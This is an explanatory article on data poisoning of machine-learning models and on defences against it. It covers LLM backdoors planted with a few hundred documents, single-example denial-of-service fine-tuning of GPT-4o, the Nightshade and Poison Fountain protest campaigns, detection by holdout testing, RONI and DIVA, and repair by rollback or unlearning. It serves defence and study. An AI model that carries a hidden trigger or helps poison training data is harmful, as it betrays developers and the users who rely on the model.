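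The measurements fit this explanation. In Anthropic's account of the study, the perplexity of answers without the trigger stays low and flat throughout training. Souly and colleagues also found that their poisoned fine-tuned models did about as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports a similar result for models poisoned to misbehave on particular tasks. With 1% poison, scores on three general benchmarks differed from those of the original models by an average of one percentage point and a maximum of 3.4. The poisoned model did slightly better in 16 of 36 comparisons.

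Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor created by the 250 documents survives realistic post-training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Anthropic says the number of documents needed may not stay constant for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also doubts that the finding helps attackers much, because their main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

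In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) use "denial of service" in another sense, for attacks that make a model's answers longer rather than less accurate. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o with a single poisoned example, for less than a dollar, and it then repeated itself up to the limit of 16,000 tokens, compared with about 500 before.

### Nightshade and protest poisoning

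Some people poison data openly, as a protest or to protect their work, such as artists who use Nightshade against image generators. *Nightshade* (2023) calls the attack "prompt-specific", meaning it aims to spoil what a generator draws for particular words. This is closer to targeted poisoning than to a general loss of quality.

The poison is hard to filter out by training loss, which TRIM and similar defences use. In one test, such a filter found only 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones, though 73% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Large web datasets contain many odd pictures and wrong captions, which also have a high loss.

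A real dataset would be even harder to filter. The three percentages imply that more than a third of the test images were poisoned. If only 0.1% were poisoned, the same filter would flag about 200 clean images for every poisoned one, and the developer would lose a tenth of the clean data while removing less than half of the poisoned images.

A filter built for this kind of noise works better. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one such filter, LightShed, which trains a network to reconstruct the noise in an altered picture and then subtracts it. This works on noise like Nightshade's because it follows regular patterns. An image generator's developer who expects Nightshade can therefore remove at least some of its noise, as with the noise in unlearnable datasets.

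In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign with a much broader target. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the group asks website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned data, which is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The group says on its website that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and one member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the campaign work for major US AI companies.

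This is a declared attempt at availability poisoning, but Landymore reports no effect on any model. He says it is unclear how many website owners will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter the data out. The amount needed is also likely to be large. Poisoning 1% of a trillion-token training set would take 10 billion tokens of bad code. The study of 250 documents does not show that a smaller amount would be enough, because this attack would have to make a model write worse code for everyone, without a trigger. Subtle bugs may be hard to filter, but ordinary code on the web also contains plenty of bugs, and models still learn to program from it.

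The Reddit forum r/poison also started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that groups spreading misinformation once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages the search engine finds when the question is asked, so the false claim could have reached the summary without entering any model's training data. In that case, it would disappear once the search engine stopped returning those pages.

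## Detecting an attack from a drop in metrics

A developer who can't keep every attacker out of the training data can still test the finished model for damage. Vassilev and colleagues consider availability poisoning usually detectable this way, because it greatly lowers standard metrics such as accuracy and recall. They add that detecting it during testing or deployment may be less desirable than preventing it during training. By then the developer has paid for the training, and if the model is already in use, its errors have affected people.

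Detection also requires a clean holdout set and some idea of what an unpoisoned model would score on it, and many developers lack one or the other.

### How large a drop has to be

Suppose a spam filter is 95% accurate and the developer retrains it every week. Even if its true accuracy stays the same, its score varies from test to test, because each test covers only a sample of the mail. For a true accuracy a and n test emails, the standard deviation of the score is

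√(a(1 − a) / n)

With 1,000 emails, this is 0.69 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the score is more than 1.645 standard deviations below 95%, which happens by chance about one time in 20. The last column shows how far the true accuracy must fall for the alarm to go off 80% of the time:

| Emails in the holdout | Drop in score that raises an alarm | True drop caught 80% of the time |
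|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

These thresholds apply only if the developer knows the old accuracy exactly. If the 95% comes from a test on a different sample of 1,000 emails, that figure is uncertain too, and the threshold for the new sample rises from 1.1 to 1.6 points.

Frequent testing causes false alarms. Testing on a fresh holdout every week at the 5% significance level gives two or three a year without any attack. With 1,000 emails in each holdout, a threshold of 2.1 points would reduce this to about one in 19 years, but the developer would miss more real attacks.

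### Which attacks such a test would catch

The experiments by Khan and Abusaqer can be used to check the NIST claim. For their test sets of 2,000 images, the threshold is between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model's clean accuracy. All 12 of their label-flipping attacks on linear models lowered accuracy by more than the threshold, but none of the six on random forests did.

The attacks on the forests would escape notice because they did so little damage. An availability attacker wants to lower the same metric the developer measures, so with a large clean holdout, an attack can stay hidden only if its average effect is small. A small effect can still matter in a large service. If a filter handles a million emails a day, losing half a percentage point of accuracy means 5,000 more errors a day.

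Models with backdoors usually pass such a test. Khan and Abusaqer also stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square on some training images and labelled them all as class 0. The trained models then assigned 97% to 100% of other test images with the square to class 0. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than the threshold in only one of 18 cases, a linear SVM that lost 3.3 points at a poison rate of 20%. In three cases it rose slightly. The language models that learned to produce gibberish after training on 250 poisoned documents also performed normally without the trigger. A normal score is therefore good evidence against a damaging availability attack, but not against a backdoor.

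### Comparing two models on the same holdout

A developer who still has the previous model can test both versions on the same emails. McNemar's test uses only the emails on which exactly one of the two is right. Let b be the number that only the old model classifies correctly, and c the number that only the new one does. If the two models are equally accurate, each of these emails is as likely to count towards b as towards c, so

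z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

is usually close to zero. A value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, it is better to calculate the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses.

Suppose the old filter classifies 950 of 1,000 emails correctly and the new one 940. The drop of one percentage point is below the ordinary threshold of 1.1 points. But if 14 emails are classified correctly only by the old filter (b) and 4 only by the new one (c), z is 2.4, and the exact probability of a result this lopsided by chance is about 1.5%. If b is 40 and c is 30, the drop is the same but z is only 1.2, so chance is a plausible explanation. The test is most sensitive when the new model agrees with the old one on nearly all emails and most of the differences are new errors.

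A significant result means the new model is probably less accurate than the old one, but it doesn't identify the cause. Two neural networks trained on identical data can also differ in accuracy, so the developer can train several on the same trusted data to measure how much their accuracy normally varies.

### Tracking each class separately

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in a small class. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 test emails are spam, and before an attack the filter catches 19 of them. After the attack it catches 14. Overall accuracy falls by only half a point, which is well within normal variation, but recall on spam falls from 95% to 70%. A filter whose recall was still 95% would miss six or more of the 20 only about once in 3,000 tests.

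The back-gradient attack on the digit 8 is a less extreme case. Roughly a tenth of the test images are 8s, so the attack would lower overall accuracy by only about three points.

A malware class can be as narrow as one family of ransomware. Vassilev and colleagues cite an incident at VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, in which attackers caused one such family to be misclassified by submitting similar, but not identical, samples through a popular sharing platform. This was targeted poisoning, and if the family made up a small share of all files, the service's overall accuracy would hardly have changed.

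Testing more classes increases the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level, one for each class, give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Testing each class at the 0.5% level brings the total risk back to about 5%, but makes small losses harder to detect.

### When the holdout is poisoned too

Developers often collect one pool of labelled data and split it at random into training and test sets. If the pool contains poison, so does the test set, and the accuracy measured on it can be higher or lower than the model's accuracy on clean data.

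Random label flips in the holdout can cause a false alarm. Suppose a model for two classes is 95% accurate and a share r of the holdout labels is wrong. The model then scores

(1 − r) × 95% + r × 5%

When some of the test labels are flipped, a binary classifier's measured accuracy includes cases in which the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With 10% of the labels flipped, a model that is 95% accurate scores 86%, although nothing is wrong with the model. The flips also shrink real differences, so a true loss of five points is measured as four.

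Label flips concentrated on one kind of input can hide an attack if they also reach the holdout data. Suppose 10% of all mail consists of invoices, and the attacker gets them labelled as spam in both the training data and the holdout. The model learns this rule as well as it learns everything else. Of 1,000 test emails, it classifies 855 of the 900 other emails correctly and matches the false labels on 95 of the 100 invoices, so its measured accuracy is 95%. Its real accuracy is 86%, because it classifies only five invoices correctly.

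| | Model trained on clean data | Model trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 86% |
| Score on the poisoned holdout | 86% | 95% |

A developer who chose between the two models by this score would keep the poisoned one. A larger holdout from the same pool wouldn't help, because it would contain the same false labels.

The remedy is a holdout from another source, such as examples that trusted staff have labelled. Even a small one can reveal damage on this scale. With 200 correctly labelled emails, the alarm threshold is a drop of 2.5 points, so a fall from 95% to 86% would almost certainly trigger the alarm.

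If no trusted source exists, the developer can look for clean examples within the suspect data. *Meta Sift* observes that a model trained on the clean part of a dataset has a high loss on the poisoned part. It uses bilevel optimisation to search for a subset with this property, and reports that the selected examples were all clean under a wide range of attacks. The result depends on the poison differing from the clean data. A subset chosen for its consistency may also leave out unusual clean examples, which could make a model's score on it too high.

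### RONI, a test for each example

Instead of waiting for the finished model, a developer can measure the harm that each new example does before training on it. Nelson and colleagues designed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) for this purpose. (Vassilev and colleagues mistakenly call it "Region of Non-Interest".) For each new email, RONI works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the existing mail.
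2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many more validation emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new email if the average harm is above a threshold.

The training sets are tiny so that one email has a visible effect. The new email is almost 5% of a set of 21, but only 0.01% of a set of 10,000.

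In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven versions of their dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate validation emails delivered by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a threshold between the two figures caught every attack email without a false alarm.

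The method takes little computation for SpamBayes, which only counts words. It would take far more for a neural network, which learns little from 20 examples and would need a much larger training set for each test. If one training run takes an hour, testing 50,000 images one by one takes 5.7 years, even with a single draw for each.

RONI also misses poison that does harm only in groups. For example, a classifier might give each input the majority label of its three nearest training examples. One mislabelled example near a clean input doesn't change the prediction if the other two neighbours are correctly labelled, but two mislabelled examples at the same spot form a majority. RONI tests each of them with a small random sample that rarely contains the other, so it usually detects no harm and accepts both.

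Poison aimed at a future email can also go undetected. Nelson and colleagues tested a focused attack, sending spam that contained words they expected to appear in one legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid. RONI couldn't distinguish these emails from ordinary spam because the damage hardly showed on the validation mail.

### DIVA, a test for the whole dataset

RONI assumes that the existing data are clean enough to judge new examples. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, address the harder case in which a developer receives a whole dataset and can trust none of it. Their method, DIVA, estimates what a model trained on the data would score on a clean test set, without having such a set. It learns to make this estimate from other datasets:

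1. Collect many datasets with trustworthy labels, and divide each into a training set and a test set.
2. Make several versions of each training set: a clean one, some with random label noise, and some poisoned at various rates with the label-flipping attack Falfa.
3. Describe each version by more than 20 complexity measures, such as how much the classes overlap and how well simple classifiers can separate them.
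4. Train a classifier on each version and record its accuracy on the clean test set.
5. Fit a ridge regression that predicts this accuracy from the complexity measures.

To check a new dataset, DIVA measures a classifier's accuracy on the data as they stand, usually by cross-validation. It calculates the dataset's complexity measures and uses them to predict the accuracy on clean data. If the measured accuracy exceeds the prediction by more than a threshold, DIVA flags the dataset. For a measured accuracy of 90% and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is 4.5 points, so DIVA flags the dataset if the predicted accuracy is below 85.5%.

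The comparison works because chosen label flips, unlike random ones, often leave accuracy on the poisoned data high while accuracy on clean data falls.

The predictions are imprecise, however. On ten real datasets that DIVA had not seen before, the typical error was 10 to 12 percentage points, more than twice the threshold in the example. The AUC for telling poisoned datasets from clean ones was 0.76 for Falfa, 0.78 for alfa and 0.60 for the 2012 SVM attack. Chang and colleagues say the last figure is low partly because the attack failed to lower accuracy on half the datasets.

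They also compared DIVA with relabelling by nearest neighbours, which they adapted to flag a dataset when it changes too many labels. The figures below come from synthetic datasets without label noise. Both methods wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones:

| Poison rate | Poisoned datasets flagged by DIVA | Flagged by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 14% |
| 10% | 28% | 30% |
| 20% | 52% | 48% |
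| 30% | 64% | 40% |
| 40% | 66% | 32% |

The older method does substantially worse than DIVA at high poison rates, but Chang and colleagues state this conclusion too broadly. At poison rates of 5% and 10%, the two methods are about equal and miss most attacks. DIVA also raises false alarms when a dataset contains honest labelling errors. When 20% of the labels in clean datasets were wrong at random, it flagged 28% of those datasets.

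If poisoning is rare, most of DIVA's alarms will be false, as with the loss filter tested on Nightshade. Suppose one dataset in 100 is poisoned at a rate of 20%. Among 10,000 datasets, DIVA would flag 52 of the 100 poisoned ones and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be real. It could still help a developer decide which datasets to examine by hand, but it can't replace a few hundred trusted labels.

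### Slow attacks on models that keep learning

Vassilev and colleagues list three systems that attackers poisoned, or tried to poison, after release: VirusTotal, Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. All three systems kept updating on new data, so a test before release could not have caught the attacks.

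An attacker who poisons the data gradually can also stay below the threshold of a regular test. If poison lowers the spam filter's accuracy by 0.3 points at each weekly retraining, a developer who compares each version only with the previous one will usually see nothing unusual on a holdout of 1,000 emails. After 20 weeks, accuracy will have fallen from 95% to 89%.

Comparing every version with the original model solves this problem, because the total loss passes 1.1 points after about four weeks. The developer should keep the old holdout for this comparison, but its emails gradually become less typical of current mail, so fresh test emails labelled by someone trustworthy are also needed.

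Attackers who poison data slowly can also exploit retraining that is meant to keep up with real change, as they could with the network monitor. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. These systems retrain because a plant's normal signals shift over time.

### Finding the cause

Accuracy can fall without an attack. Spammers may change their wording, an annotator may misunderstand the instructions, or a programmer may introduce a bug. Changes over time in the inputs or their correct labels are known as data drift. A developer can narrow down the cause with a few comparisons, all scored on trusted labels:

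1. Test the old model on recent data. If it also does worse than before, drift is at least part of the cause.
2. Retrain on the old data with the current code, and test on the old holdout. If accuracy is still low, the fault probably lies in the code or the settings.
3. If the old data still give a good model, retrain on the new data without some of the batches. If accuracy recovers, the omitted batches contain the problem.

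If one of 64 batches is bad, the third comparison can find it in six runs instead of 64. The developer leaves out half of the batches, sees whether accuracy recovers, and keeps halving the suspect group. Poison spread thinly over many batches is harder to find, because leaving out any one of them has little effect on accuracy.

Metrics are less useful for telling an attack from an accidental labelling error. A large loss of accuracy from a few wrong labels suggests an attack, since random errors usually do much less harm than chosen ones. But an annotator who labels all invoices as spam by mistake causes the same damage as one who does it on purpose. The immediate repair is the same in both cases, but to establish intent the developer needs other evidence, such as which accounts supplied the labels and when.

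### Rolling back and retraining

The quickest repair is to put the last good version of the model back into service. This requires the developer to have kept that version, and after a slow attack the most recent version that passed its weekly test may already be poisoned. An old model also grows less accurate as its inputs change, so a rollback is mainly a temporary measure while the developer cleans the data and retrains.

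Retraining without the suspect batches removes their influence completely if the developer starts from fresh parameters and has found all the poison. Retraining this way requires records of where each example came from. Vassilev and colleagues recommend protecting these records, and the datasets themselves, against tampering. They also describe poison forensics, which traces an attack noticed while the model is in use back to the training examples responsible.

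A full retraining may be too expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model at a lower cost. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods and told each one exactly which examples were poisoned. For availability poisoning, they used gradient cancelling against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after ten epochs of unlearning, a tenth of the original training time:

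| Model | 1.5% poison | 2% poison | 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, no repair | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, a teacher-and-student method | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

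The paper's title is too strong for this kind of attack. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, continuing to train on the clean data recovered 87% of the lost accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that this method can alleviate availability poisoning in image classifiers. They also write that SCRUB completely fails against it, but SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Other methods made the damaged model worse. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

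None of the methods matched full retraining, and the paper's title is more accurate for other kinds of poison. Continued training on clean data typically failed to remove targeted poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues also added random noise, too faint to affect accuracy, to some training examples and then looked for traces of it in the model. None of the eight methods erased the traces completely across the tasks. A model can therefore regain most of its accuracy while the poison still influences it.

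Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo, and support them with tests on simple linear models. Poison moves the parameters much further than the same number of random clean examples would, so reversing the change takes more steps. It also moves them in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data does little to move them back.

Results for label flipping are also mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on a ResNet-18 with 2,500 or 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 training images. One method, PGU, failed to preserve test accuracy when the number of images to remove rose to 5,000. The study again assumed that the developer had already identified the poison, which is often the hardest part in practice.

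Attackers can also exploit the repair process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit poisoned data and ask for its deletion. The data make certain unlearning methods run slowly, so the attack uses more of the developer's computing time even if accuracy doesn't fall. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker plants two sets of examples that largely cancel each other out. When the developer deletes one set on request and retrains, the other takes effect and the model misclassifies a chosen input. This is a targeted attack, so the retrained model could still pass a test of overall accuracy.
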